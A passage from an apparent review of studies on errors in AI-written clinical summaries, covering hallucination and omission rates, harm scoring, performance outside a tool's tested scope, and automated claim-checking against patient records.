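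The newest result is also the most favourable to AI. In November 2026, researchers at Stony Brook University in New York State published a comparison of AI and physician summaries for 60 internal medicine stays of 7 to 21 days. Head Topics' *AI Discharge Summaries Improve Accuracy And Clinician Satisfaction At Stony Brook* (2026) reports that reviewers preferred the AI summary in 95% of cases. They also noticed fewer missing details in the AI summaries than in the physicians', the opposite of what the San Francisco reviewers found.

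Both results could be right. Condensing three weeks of notes is hard for a tired doctor, and fatigue doesn't affect software, so the model may have its biggest advantage on the long stays that earlier studies left out. Clinicians had also helped design the Stony Brook tool around what they needed after discharge. But the Head Topics account doesn't include the model's name or the number of errors, and a strong preference for a text doesn't measure its accuracy. Both kinds of summary contained errors. The reviewers found no significant difference in how harmful these were likely to be, though with 60 patients a real difference could easily go undetected.

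In *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, blinded reviewers also rated the AI's one-line summaries as more accurate than the physicians' (4.18 versus 3.40).

### Simulated primary care records

Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, used fictional patients to avoid the privacy problem. Seven British general practitioners wrote 70 records, each with ten consultations over at least two years. GPT-4 and a practitioner who had not written the record each summarised it in about 100 words. Three other practitioners then rated both summaries with access to the full record.

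Raters pointed out 11 errors in the AI summaries and 12 in the doctors'. Overall, they slightly preferred the doctors' versions, scoring them 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00 for the AI's. The AI summaries were less likely to leave out something important but had more padding. Raters agreed that a summary contained nothing superfluous in 92% of ratings for the doctors' versions and 41% for the AI's.

One weakness of the study is that the same seven practitioners invented the records, wrote the human summaries and did the rating. Invented records are also likely to be more orderly than real ones. The blinding barely worked, because the raters guessed correctly in 90% of cases whether a doctor or the model had written a summary. Their existing opinions of AI could therefore have influenced their scores.

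### Errors in everyday use

All these studies tested summaries that researchers had requested, but Shah and colleagues at Stanford counted errors in summaries that clinicians had requested during their work. A 10% sample of ChatEHR conversations from September to December 2025 contained 719 summaries. They averaged 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies each, or 2.33 unsupported claims per summary.

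Half the summaries had no more than one unsupported claim, so the other half must have averaged about four for the overall average to reach 2.33. A doctor who happens to check a few of the good ones could overrate the tool.

Checking 719 summaries by hand against records of this size would have taken too long, so the team adapted VeriFact, an automated method that splits a summary into single statements and searches the record for text that supports or contradicts each one. VeriFact doesn't detect omissions, which made up 60% of all errors in the San Francisco discharge drafts, so the true error figure for the ChatEHR summaries may well be much higher than 2.33.

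The Stanford team also looked by hand at errors from an earlier sample of 447 summaries, which clinicians had generated during the pilot in July 2025. The typical mistakes were:

- events in the wrong order
- wrong numbers, such as laboratory values or vital signs
- actions attributed to the wrong person
- a wrong impression of the overall plan, such as mistaking tests for a lung problem for tests for a heart problem

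A draft can contain an error even when most of the details involved are in the record. For example, it may give Tuesday's potassium result the wrong date, or say the surgeon recommended a drug when the cardiologist did. A doctor who searches the record for the drug's name will find it and may accept the draft without noticing that it credits the wrong person.

ChatEHR users can also rate an answer with a thumbs up or down. Summaries of a patient's history got a thumbs up in 73% of ratings, but only about 5% of users left any. A satisfied user may have missed a mistake, so these ratings can't replace a count of errors.

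### Why the rates differ

Reported error rates depend most on the unit of counting. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues (2025) found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences in summaries of consultations between doctors and patients. This task is closer to a scribe's work than to summarizing patient records. One of the researchers works for Tortus AI, a London company.

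That sounds tiny, but a summary has many sentences. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, and the errors are independent of one another, the chance that a 20-sentence summary contains at least one is:

*1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁰ ≈ 0.26*

So about one summary in four would contain a hallucination. A doctor who reads ten summaries in a day would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one hallucination.

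The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a confusing history can cause several in the same summary. For example, if hallucinations always came in adjacent pairs, the chance that a summary contains any would fall to about 14%, but each affected summary would have at least two.

The 42% rate per summary can also be converted to a rate per sentence. GPT-4's emergency summaries had a median of 235 words, or roughly 16 sentences of 15 words. For 42% of such summaries to contain a hallucination, about 3% of the sentences would have to contain one. That is only about twice the other study's 1.47%, although the two headline figures differ almost thirtyfold. The blanked-out words explain some of the remaining gap.

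Each unit can also make a tool look better than it is. Short summaries do well on errors per summary because they contain less that could be wrong. Adding true but useless sentences lowers the number of errors per sentence without removing any errors.

| Summaries | What the model read | Who found the errors | Unsupported claims | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco discharge narratives | All notes from a stay of 3 to 6 days | Hospital physicians | 1.16 per draft | 1.75 per draft |
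| San Francisco emergency summaries (GPT-4) | One note | Emergency residents | Hallucinations in 42% of drafts, inaccuracies in 10% | In 47% of drafts |
| Simulated primary care records | Ten invented consultations | General practitioners | 11 in 70 drafts | Rated, not counted |
| ChatEHR in everyday use | Whatever part of the record the user chose | Software | 2.33 per draft | Not counted |

Errors also depend on the material the model reads. ChatEHR's summaries had twice as many unsupported claims as the San Francisco discharge drafts, although they were generated over a year later. ChatEHR handles much longer records and open-ended requests, whereas the San Francisco model had one short stay and a fixed prompt, so the difference doesn't show that models got worse. The kind of error also changes. Hallucinations far outnumbered inaccuracies in the emergency summaries, but in ChatEHR's it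 was the other way round. A long record contains dozens of potassium results that the model can mix up, while a single short note leaves gaps that it may fill with unsupported details.

People also disagree about what an error is. Before the San Francisco discharge study began, its 14 hospital physicians practised classifying errors on two cases, and eight did badly enough to need retraining. Definitions also vary between studies. The UC San Diego researchers called the wrongly graded heart valve a hallucination, but it would be an inaccuracy under the rule that Williams and colleagues used. Stanford avoids this disagreement by counting both as unsupported claims. That doesn't work for omissions, because a reviewer first has to decide what belonged in the summary.

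The age of the models is the hardest factor to isolate. The two San Francisco studies and the primary care study all used versions of GPT-4 or older models, which their makers have since replaced several times. Current models probably make fewer plain factual errors on the same notes, but nobody can work out how many fewer from these studies, because they differ in task, judges and definitions as well as in model.

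### How harmful the errors are

Most errors in a summary do no damage. Misstating whether a patient used to smoke or drink, for example, seldom changes what happens in the next week. Both San Francisco studies therefore also scored each error for potential harm, using a scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, where 0 means no potential for harm, 1 means distress or inconvenience, 2 means additional treatment, 3 means temporary harm, 4 or more means permanent harm, and 7 means death.

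The average score per error was low, at 0.57 in the emergency summaries, 1.35 in the discharge drafts and 1.34 in the physicians' own narratives. But an average is a poor guide to danger because trivial errors pull it down. For example, ten errors that score 0 and one that could kill the patient average 0.64.

In the emergency summaries, three errors scored 4 or more. In one, GPT-4 gave the diagnosis as vertigo, probably caused by a stroke, when the patient actually had migraine. The model was again filling in blanked-out text, so a live tool might not have made this mistake. The other two errors were omissions. One summary didn't mention that staff had called a stroke emergency, and another left out an eye pressure measurement.

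In the discharge narratives, six errors in the AI drafts and five in the physicians' versions scored 4 or higher. Ten of those 11 errors were omissions, so eliminating an AI tool's hallucinations would still leave most of its dangerous errors in place.

Reviewers rated the AI discharge drafts as more harmful overall, at 0.84 against 0.36, although the average error was equally harmful in both versions. The most likely reason is that the AI drafts contained more errors. Both scores are below 1, the level of distress or inconvenience, and only one of the 100 drafts scored 4 or more overall.

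All these scores are a reader's estimate of the harm an error could cause. One emergency physician scored every error in the emergency study, and neither study followed patients to see whether any were harmed. Whether an error causes harm depends on what the next person to use the summary does. A pharmacist may well query a wrong dose, but nobody will query a test result that the summary leaves out.

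### Lost reasoning and lost doubt

A draft can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a patient is admitted with breathlessness. The notes list pneumonia as the most likely cause, with a blood clot in the lung still possible, and record that the team put off a scan because the patient's kidneys were too weak for the contrast dye. The draft reads, "Treated for pneumonia with antibiotics." This is accurate, but if the breathlessness comes back, the next doctor won't know that nobody ruled out a clot, or why there was no scan.

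Summaries easily lose uncertainty because it takes space to express. "Pneumonia" is one word, but explaining the doubt about it takes two sentences. Without that explanation, the diagnosis looks settled, and later notes may copy it as fact. This error is harder to catch than a missing allergy, which someone might think to ask about, because a diagnosis that looks certain gives a busy doctor no reason to question it.

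The reasons for a treatment also matter, because the next doctor needs them to decide whether to continue it. In the primary care study, GPT-4 wrote that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the diabetes was getting worse. According to the record, the doctor had increased it because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. A doctor who believed the draft might add a second drug to treat a deterioration that no test had shown.

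In two of the emergency summaries, GPT-4 also reported an interim plan as the final one. One summary still listed laboratory tests and psychiatric advice as outstanding, although the team had already decided that the patient could safely go home.

The problem seems to persist in newer systems. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that in Stanford's pilot of MedAgentBrief with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, the omissions included diagnostic uncertainty and competing diagnoses. For the emergency one-liners, reviewers found more contextual nuance in the physicians' versions, though they scored the AI versions higher. Physicians who took part in the decision have an advantage here because they remember what they were worried about. A doctor who takes over on the last day of a long stay has to reconstruct the reasoning from the notes, much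 as the model does.

Statement-by-statement checking can't detect most of these losses. Every statement in the pneumonia draft has support in the record, so Stanford's method would count no errors. A physician searching for omissions might count one, or none if the pneumonia seemed convincing.

*DistillNote* (2025) instead measures how useful a summary is for a particular task. The researchers generated more than 192,000 summaries and compared heart-failure predictions made from summaries with those made from the full notes. Predictions from the summaries kept between 93% and 99% of the original performance, measured by AUROC, the probability that a prediction ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it.

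Those percentages slightly overstate how much the summaries preserve, because guessing alone gives an AUROC of 0.5. If the full notes scored 0.80, for instance, keeping 93% of that would mean 0.74, a loss of about a fifth of the improvement over guessing. The method is attractive because nobody has to agree on a list of essential facts beforehand, but it covers only one question at a time. A summary could preserve everything that predicts heart failure and still omit a surgeon's reason for not operating.

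### Differences between groups of patients

An average error rate can also hide that summaries are worse for some patients than for others. The reviewers of the simulated primary care records judged bias to be rare in both the AI's and the doctors' summaries. That is mildly reassuring, but a reviewer who reads one summary of one patient can spot only crude bias. If a model tends to describe the same disability in stronger terms for men than for women, each summary may look reasonable by itself.

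Comparing error rates between groups requires far more patients than most of these studies had. The emergency sample included 39 white and 18 Black patients. Because 42% of summaries overall contained a hallucination, the rates for these two groups would have to differ by about 28 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A 10-point difference would matter a great deal to patients but would almost certainly go undetected.

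Researchers can test for gender differences more sensitively by taking a real care record and changing only the name, pronouns and other signs of gender. The model summarises both versions, and the researchers compare which health problems appear and how strongly the summaries describe them. Both versions describe the same illnesses, so differences in illness between men and women can't explain the result. Researchers have to repeat the test over many records, because a model's wording can vary between runs even when the record is unchanged. The test also works badly for conditions tied to sex, such as pregnancy. The results matter most where a summary helps to decide who gets care. If a summary understates a woman's difficulties with washing and dressing, she may be offered less help at home than a man with the same needs.

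Shah and colleagues point out that disparities in the data can lead to gaps in performance even when a tool receives no demographic information, such as gender or ethnicity. For example, a patient who needs an interpreter may have a less detailed history in the notes, which leaves the model with less to summarise. The notes can also contain a doctor's prejudice. If a doctor unfairly calls a patient "non-compliant" and the draft repeats the word, checking the draft against the record will not reveal the problem.

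## Why a tool does worse outside its intended scope

A tool's error rate is an average over the records used to test it. Distribution shift is a difference between those records and the ones the tool now receives, and it can raise the error rate even if the software stays the same. Suppose a summariser makes one error on a short hospital stay and four on a long one. If 80% of the test stays were short, it averaged 1.6 errors per summary in testing, but it will average 3.4 on a ward where 80% of stays are long.

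A tool may do worse on a new ward because the ward has a different mix of familiar cases. It may also receive records unlike any in its test set, and then nobody can work out the new error rate from the old one. These records may use unfamiliar vocabulary or have the important facts in a different place. Sometimes the record is ordinary, but the reader needs different facts from it than the ones the test covered.

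Researchers have seldom counted a finished summariser's errors again in a second setting. Much of the evidence therefore comes from related tasks, such as sorting sentences or finding diagnoses. A summariser does similar work, but a drop in performance on one of these tasks can't be converted directly into a number of errors per summary.

### Two pilots at Stanford

In Stanford's two early pilots, two thirds of the ear, nose and throat histories were usable, but only one eighth of the nursing shift summaries were. The pilots, which Shah and colleagues date to 2024, used different data, prompts and tasks, and any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

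The clinic's tool covered 29 patients of three physicians over six weeks. It summarized notes, in which a clinician has usually explained why a fact matters. The nursing tool drew on medications, measurements and flowsheets, the tables in which nurses enter vital signs and other readings through the day. A column of blood pressures has no such explanation, so the model has to select which readings to mention. The readings must also be up to date, because a handoff summary that lacks the last hour of data is of little use.

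The nursing prompt was written around acute chest pain, so it might work poorly for a patient recovering from a hip operation. But Shah and colleagues don't report how many test patients had chest pain. If most did, the prompt suited them, and its focus on chest pain explains little of the poor result.

The tasks differ too. A throat specialist wants the history of one complaint, while a nurse starting a shift wants to know what has changed and what is due next. Later ratings of ChatEHR varied by task, with a thumbs up in 96% of ratings for answers about barriers to discharge and 73% for patient histories.

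The Stanford team concluded that the nursing tool needed major changes to both its context and its prompt. It did not report rerunning the tool with only one of them changed, so how much each contributed is unknown. The data were probably a large part of the problem, since even a chest-pain prompt includes vital signs and drugs, which matter for most patients. The comparison is also rough because physicians judged one tool and nurses the other, and the number of nursing summaries is unknown.

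### One prompt for emergency and primary care

Of the ten physicians who tested Epic's summariser at UC San Diego, six worked in emergency medicine and four in primary care. They chose the notes themselves, but the fixed prompt was the same for both groups. Kahl and colleagues collected ratings of 208 summaries in August and September 2024, of which 147 came with written comments. Two reviewers sorted the comments by content, and one comment could fall into several categories. These were the main ones:

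| Content of the comment | Number |
|---|---|
| Accurate or relevant information | 71 |
| Missing information | 46 |
| Token limit or other technical limit | 27 |
| Confusing information | 20 |
| Irrelevant information | 17 |
| Hallucination or other false statement | 5 |

These are counts of what physicians noticed and chose to mention, so they aren't error rates. Missing information is hard to notice, so the true number of omissions could be well above 46. The five false statements may also be an undercount.

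Patients with long notes stood to gain most from a summary, but the 8,192-token limit made them the most likely to have notes left out.

The complaints about irrelevant information fit the idea that one prompt could not suit both groups. One physician objected to a summary that listed bunions and chicken pox when what mattered was the patient's colonoscopy. A family doctor meeting her for the first time might have wanted some of that list. But Kahl and colleagues did not separate the comments by specialty, so their explanation remains untested.

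The researchers expect similar results at other hospitals because Epic supplies the same prompt to all of them. That seems too confident, since the prompt could do better or worse with other hospitals' longer or shorter notes, different templates and different readers. The counts are also a poor guide to Epic's current tools because the model dated from March 2023.

### Telling a model failure from a prompt or data failure

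Some of the San Diego omissions occurred when the context window had room for only two notes, so the model never received the rest of the history. But the model did receive the relevant note about the kidney transplant work-up and still left the work-up out. A bigger context window would make room for the missing notes, but fixing the transplant omission would require a different prompt or a better model.

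Developers can usually find the cause if they have kept the exact text that the software sent:

1. They look for the missing fact in that text. If it isn't there, the selection of data failed.
2. If it is there, they add a request for that kind of fact to the prompt and run the summary again, several times, because the output varies. If the fact now appears reliably, the old prompt was at fault.
3. If the fact is still missing or wrong, they send only the note that contains it. Success at this point suggests that the model lost the fact among the other text. If the model still fails, it probably can't interpret the passage.

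In *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions*, a study at the Mayo Clinic, Sorin, Collins and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-70B write the closing impression for 599 reports on scans of the lung arteries. The prompt contained either no examples, a fixed set of random examples, or the most similar reports from a bank of 11,399. The drafts came closer to the radiologists' own wording when the prompt included similar reports. Since the models were the same throughout, at least part of the mismatch with the radiologists' wording came from the prompt. The study scored similarity of text, which does not show whether the drafts had fewer errors.

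### Another specialty

An obstetric note may introduce a patient as "G6P4013". This means she is in her sixth pregnancy, has had four births at term, no premature births and one pregnancy that ended early, and has three living children. The code rarely appears outside obstetrics. Headings also vary, and the same plan can appear under "Impression and Plan", "A/P" or "A:P:". A tool that collects only sections with headings it recognizes could miss the plan.

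Karacan, Di Eugenio and Thornton (2026), in *Bridging the Domain Divide*, measured how well models cope with such notes. They trained language models of an older, smaller type to assign each line of a note to its section, using notes from an American intensive-care database. Then they tested them on 100 obstetric admission notes. The score for each section combines precision, the share of lines assigned to it that belong there, with recall, the share of its lines that the model found:

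*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for all sections, so a rare section counts as much as a common one, and a perfect score is 1. The trained models scored between 0.67 and 0.69 on intensive-care notes and between 0.39 and 0.50 on obstetric ones. The researchers had left headings specific to obstetrics out of this test, so the lower scores came from sections the models had been trained to recognise.

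### From adults to newborns

Age changes what the numbers in a record mean. Fifty breaths a minute is normal in a newborn and an emergency in an adult. The record also contains information about the mother, and much of the newborn's care concerns feeding and the family.

Karacan, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multidisciplinary Summarization of Hospital Stays*, wanted summaries of newborn intensive care to preserve the contributions of nurses and therapists, which long physician notes can crowd out. As a first step they trained two Llama models to sort sentences by section. The training data came from adult intensive care, and the newborn test used 227 sentences from three discharge summaries. Neither model wrote a summary. Their macro F1 scores were:

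| Model | Adult notes, after training | Newborn summaries, before training | Newborn summaries, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The patients' age explains only part of the fall from 0.92 to 0.52. Sorting was also harder in the newborn test, which had 25 categories to the adult test's 17, including separate ones for feeding, family matters and individual organ systems.

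It is more useful to compare each model's scores on the same newborn sentences before and after training on adult notes. The training did not help the small model. The larger one gained seven points, which suggests that it learned something about clinical notes in general as well as the habits of one adult unit. But the p-value was 0.24, so chance could easily explain the difference, and three summaries are a very small sample. The two models scored almost the same on adult notes, so a hospital could not have used those scores to predict any difference between them.

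### Another hospital

Hospitals that treat the same diseases can record the facts in different places. At the Inselspital in Bern, staff often record a stroke patient's other illnesses together in a section on risk factors, or inside a longer account, without listing each as a diagnosis. A model trained there may rely on that arrangement. *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* tested a Bern-trained model on 250 American discharge summaries. Macro F1 fell modestly, from 0.92 to 0.88.

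Other tools did worse when moved to a new setting. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* describes models that assign diagnosis codes to hospital records. One of them, BioMistral, had an F1 of 0.75 in live use at one hospital and 0.62 at another, where staff wrote in a different style and filled in different sections of the record. BERT, a much older model, fell from 0.42 to 0.12.

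Larger models seem to do better here too. In *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, researchers fine-tuned models on Spanish psychiatric records from one hospital and tested them on 309 documents from a second. The drop in performance ranged from 2.5% for Mixtral-8x7B to almost 20% for Qwen2.5-7B, and was generally smaller for larger models. Most of the Qwen model's drop came from concepts it failed to find, which would be omissions in a summary. Even so, every fine-tuned model did better at the second hospital than it had before fine-tuning, so training at one hospital can help at another.

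A tool does not always do worse outside its intended scope. *Improving Interactive Diagnostic Ability of a Large Language Model Agent* (2025) took a diagnostic model trained on records from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American records. Its first suggestion was correct in 18% of cases, compared with 23% for Llama 3.3 without that training. When a model trained on American records was tested on Chinese ones, it did about as well as a model without that training, at 38% against 37%.

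Some of the apparent drop in a tool's performance at a new hospital may only reflect differences in writing style. *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026) describes a model that writes reports from recordings of brain activity. At a site it hadn't trained on, the word overlap between its reports and the doctors' was 0.36, compared with 0.56 for a model trained at that site. A score that compares meaning fell by only 7.8%, so the model probably reported much the same findings in another hospital's wording. But scores that compare meaning tend to be high for any two texts on the same subject, so the small drop doesn't rule out serious errors.

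Average accuracy can also hide a drop on an important item. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* found that the source of the notes had little effect on overall accuracy, but the largest Llama model found every mention of suicidal thoughts in one set of notes and only 80% in another. A hospital that checked only overall accuracy could approve the model for both sets without noticing this difference.

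The review *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* found that models used in dementia care also generally did best on a study's own data and worse elsewhere. Only two of the studies it covered measured hallucinations or errors.

### Another language

Models are trained on far more text in some languages than in others. *Promoting health equity through linguistic justice* reports that English makes up 30% of ROOTS, a large public collection of training text in 46 languages, and that English, Chinese, French and Spanish together make up about 70%.

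How much worse a model performs in languages other than English depends on the model. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* tested two models on descriptions of epileptic seizures in French, Spanish or Chinese. When the instructions were in the same language as the description, GPT-4's performance was 1.4% lower than in English, which could be chance, while Mixtral's was 8% lower. When only the description was in another language and the instructions stayed in English, Mixtral's performance was just 2.4% lower, and a hospital can try that change in an afternoon. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, which compared Polish and English cases, also found that the gap depended strongly on the model.

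In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, even leading models (Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini) all scored lower in Turkish than in English on every measure. But the gap was largest for empathy, which hardly matters in a record summary, and smallest for safety. The Groningen study is still the most direct evidence on summaries. Its reviewers trusted fewer of the Dutch summaries written by AI than of those written by doctors.

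Language often changes along with the hospital and its customs. *Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries* covers discharge summaries from several countries. The system answered 89% of questions correctly overall, with 95% on items that had a default answer and 77% on questions specific to the patient. A summary is useful mostly for its patient-specific details. There is particularly little evidence from poorer countries. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* describes itself as the first study of its kind from Pakistan.

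### Longer records and replaced models

A longer stay gives the model more text to summarise and makes the information harder to organise. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024), a thesis based on records from Columbia University's medical centre in New York, compared hospital courses with the notes behind them. The notes are in date order, whereas doctors organise the summary by medical problem, using facts from all over the record. In a two-day stay, information about a patient's kidney trouble might be in three notes. After three weeks it might be in forty, mixed with information about five other problems, and the model has to separate the problems and put the facts about each in order. The San Francisco discharge study covered stays of three to six days, so its error counts can't be applied to a three-week stay.

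A tool can also leave its tested scope when the vendor replaces the underlying model, even if the records stay the same, because the new model may respond differently to the same prompt.

A newer model may be less safe than an older one. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models for claims broader than the original text supported. For most of the models, these claims became more common over time. The texts were research articles, many of them medical, so the result may not hold for patient notes. The equivalent error in a patient's summary would be easy to miss, for instance if "no clot seen on this limited scan" became "no clot".

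### Errors within a narrow scope

If tools do worse outside their scope, one possible remedy is to train a model on exactly the kind of documents it will receive. A study from the Charité hospital in Berlin tested this on reports of thrombectomies, operations in which a doctor threads a thin tube into a brain artery to remove the clot causing a stroke. Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, fine-tuned each model on 1,900 German reports. They then had it summarise 100 others from the same hospital, which matched the training reports in procedure, language and document type.

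A radiology resident checked the summaries from the four best models against the detailed findings, and consulted a senior neuroradiologist when they disagreed. Between 23% and 25% of each model's summaries contained a hallucination. Naming the wrong side of the brain accounted for 45% of these errors, and naming the wrong vessel for 31%. Under a stricter definition of hallucination, many of them would count as inaccuracies instead, since the report gave the correct side.

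The models also left out much of what was unusual about a case. Of the 100 reports, 53 contained important additional information, such as a complication. Depending on the model, the summaries mentioned it in 13 to 20 cases and got it completely right in only 4 to 10. One report described a bleed that had stopped by itself, but the summaries stated there had been no complication. Two models stopped mid-sentence on one very long report, even though it was within the input limit.

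These models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and the team stored most of them at low precision to save memory. Some of the impressions used for training were incomplete, which may have taught the models to leave things out. The resident did not check summaries the models wrote before fine-tuning, so the study can't show whether the training reduced errors. A close match between training and use was not enough to prevent them. BioMistral, which already had medical training, hallucinated in 25% of cases, compared with 23% for a general model from the same family.

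Other researchers are more optimistic about narrow training. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters produced coherent summaries while minimising hallucinations. Its evidence is a set of scores for similarity to doctors' summaries, including 0.91 for similarity of meaning, on notes from the same database that supplied the training data. These scores can't establish that the model minimised hallucinations. The best Berlin models scored about 0.82 on the same measure, and about a quarter of their summaries contained a hallucination. Writing "left" instead of "right" changes only one word, so it barely affects the score, but it could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side.

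### Whether large general models have solved the problem

One could reasonably object that many of the worst losses come from small or specially trained models, which few hospitals would now choose. The obstetrics study supports this objection. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters had no training for the task, yet it scored 0.67 on the obstetric notes, well above every model trained for it. Another model had first replaced the headings Llama invented, but Llama also led before that correction, with a score of 0.58. Karacan and colleagues acknowledge that the obstetric test was easier in one respect, because it had 28 possible sections while the intensive-care test had 51.

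A summary by a general model may make records easier to transfer between hospitals. *Can we generate portable representations for clinical time series data using LLMs?* (2026) used intensive-care measurements, which each hospital names and records differently. It compared converting the raw data directly into numbers for a prediction model with having a language model summarise the data first. The raw data often worked best within one hospital, but the summaries did better across hospitals, probably because they replaced local names and units with ordinary clinical language.

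The objection doesn't hold for every general model. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* sorted patients' messages by what the patients were asking for, and repeated the test on a different website. On the second site, a model trained on the first site's messages lost 9.8 percentage points, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model without that training, lost 19.6. The Turkish results and the missed suicidal thoughts also show that a tool can perform well on average and still do poorly in a particular area.

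Fairly consistent evidence suggests that large models have probably made failures of vocabulary much less common. They help much less with failures caused by missing data or incomplete prompts. No model can summarise a flowsheet reading that the software didn't send, or tailor a summary to an emergency physician if the prompt doesn't mention who will read it. Most of these tests used models from 2023 to 2025. Newer models may well do better outside their intended scope, but a missing note would cause them the same trouble.

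### Why a tool rarely gives a warning

A heart-failure summariser given a psychiatric admission record will usually produce a neat heart-failure summary. It does not compare the record with those its developers used for testing when it generates the text. A fixed template makes the mismatch harder to notice because every patient's summary has the same headings and confident tone.

Mistakes are easier to catch when the output has to come from a list. In the obstetrics study, Mistral-7B invented headings for 18% of lines, and Llama 70B for only 5 of 5,352. Software could spot every invented heading because it had the list of valid ones. It can't check a prose summary this way because there is no list of permitted sentences.

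The simplest protection is a set of rules that run before the model. The record already contains the patient's age, the department, and the language and type of each note, and software can count the tokens. If a summariser was tested only on adults, the software can check the date of birth and block a newborn's record. Such rules are easy to run and predictable, but they only cover differences that somebody anticipated.

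A more general method uses the embeddings that some tools already use to select text. Software measures the distance from a new record to the nearest records in the test set, and gives a warning if that distance is greater than for, say, 95% of in-scope records. By design, this also flags 5% of in-scope records. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 records are out of scope and the software catches 16 of them. It will also flag 49 of the other 980, so about three quarters of its warnings will be false, and doctors would soon learn to ignore them. Distance is also an imperfect measure, since an unusual record may be easy to summarise and a familiar-looking one may contain a single unfamiliar code that matters.

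Developers can also instruct the model to decline. ChatEHR's system prompt does this for questions the notes can't answer, but also allows the model to offer related findings from the same patient. Shah and colleagues chose the prompt by scoring accuracy and completeness, so their scores don't show how often the model declines when it should. The instruction also applies only when information is missing, so it doesn't stop the model from answering when it misreads an unfamiliar obstetric code.

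Stanford plans to flag answers with high uncertainty. Eminovic and colleagues propose a similar method for radiology, which would give each statement a confidence score and delete it or add a warning if the score falls below a set threshold, but they did not test it. The method depends on the model being less certain when it is wrong, and that link may weaken on unfamiliar records. Developers would have to check this link separately in each new setting.

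None of these methods would have caught a mismatch like the one suspected in San Diego. An emergency physician can open a summary suited to a family doctor even when the patient, the notes and the language are all ordinary. Software can detect this only if it also identifies who is asking and why, either by checking the user's department or by asking the user to choose a purpose before it shows the summary.

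## Automatic checks before a physician sees the draft

Software can check a draft for errors before a physician opens it. False statements are easier to find than omissions because the software can compare each statement in the draft with the record. An omission leaves nothing in the draft to check, so the software must first estimate what the summary should have included.

### Checking each claim against the record

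Stanford's count of unsupported claims in ChatEHR's summaries used an adapted version of VeriFact. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, set out the original step by step:

1. A language model breaks the draft into single claims, such as "the patient has chronic lung disease".
2. It does the same with the notes in the patient's record. The software stores the resulting facts, along with the type and time of each note and the kind of clinician who wrote it.
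3. For each claim in the draft, the software retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts.
4. An LLM judge, a language model used to check text, compares the claim with those facts. It labels the claim "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed" and gives a reason.

"Not supported" covers claims that the record contradicts or only partly backs up, while "not addressed" means the record doesn't mention the matter. In one AI summary, about a patient with an infected bile duct, VeriFact found support for 27 of 30 claims. One of the other three attributed the patient's intubation to worsening septic shock, but according to the nursing notes, staff had intubated the patient for a procedure. A doctor could easily accept the false reason because the patient had in fact been intubated.

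To test the method, Chung and colleagues took 100 patients from an American intensive-care database. Each had two hospital courses, one by a doctor and one by a language model. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements from them. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label became the reference answer, with further physicians settling disagreements. For the AI summaries, the results were:

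| Unit checked | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better at this than the average clinician. The comparison favours the software, though, because a majority vote removes many individual slips, so a clinician will usually agree with it more often than with one colleague. Suppose there are only two labels, and two clinicians each choose the right one 94% of the time, making their mistakes independently. They will agree with each other in:

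*0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 0.89*

If clinicians made mistakes independently, their 88.5% agreement on single claims would mean that each is right about 94% of the time, compared with 88.8% for VeriFact. The same calculation for whole sentences gives about 92%, level with VeriFact. Clinicians' mistakes are not independent, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that VeriFact is about as good as a clinician or slightly worse. VeriFact's percentages also come from the best of several configurations that the team tried.

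A high agreement rate is weak evidence that a checker finds errors well, because most claims in an AI summary are true. If 90% are true, a checker that approves every claim will agree with the reference answer 90% of the time and find no errors. In one of its best configurations, VeriFact never labeled a sentence from an AI summary "not addressed". It may still have caught invented sentences by labeling them "not supported", but the overall agreement rate doesn't show how many.

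Agreement rose as VeriFact retrieved more facts, and was still rising at 50, the most the team's hardware could handle. Putting the facts in date order worked no better than ranking them by relevance, which suggests that the judge makes little use of when events happened. That is worrying because events in the wrong order were among the typical errors in ChatEHR's summaries.

Splitting the text into claims also causes errors. One draft listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound and CT scans, and then their combined results. From this, the model extracted the claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound can't show. Grolleau and colleagues cite research in which the number of facts extracted from a sentence varied up to 2.6-fold between models. The number of unsupported claims counted in a summary therefore depends partly on which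 model split the text.

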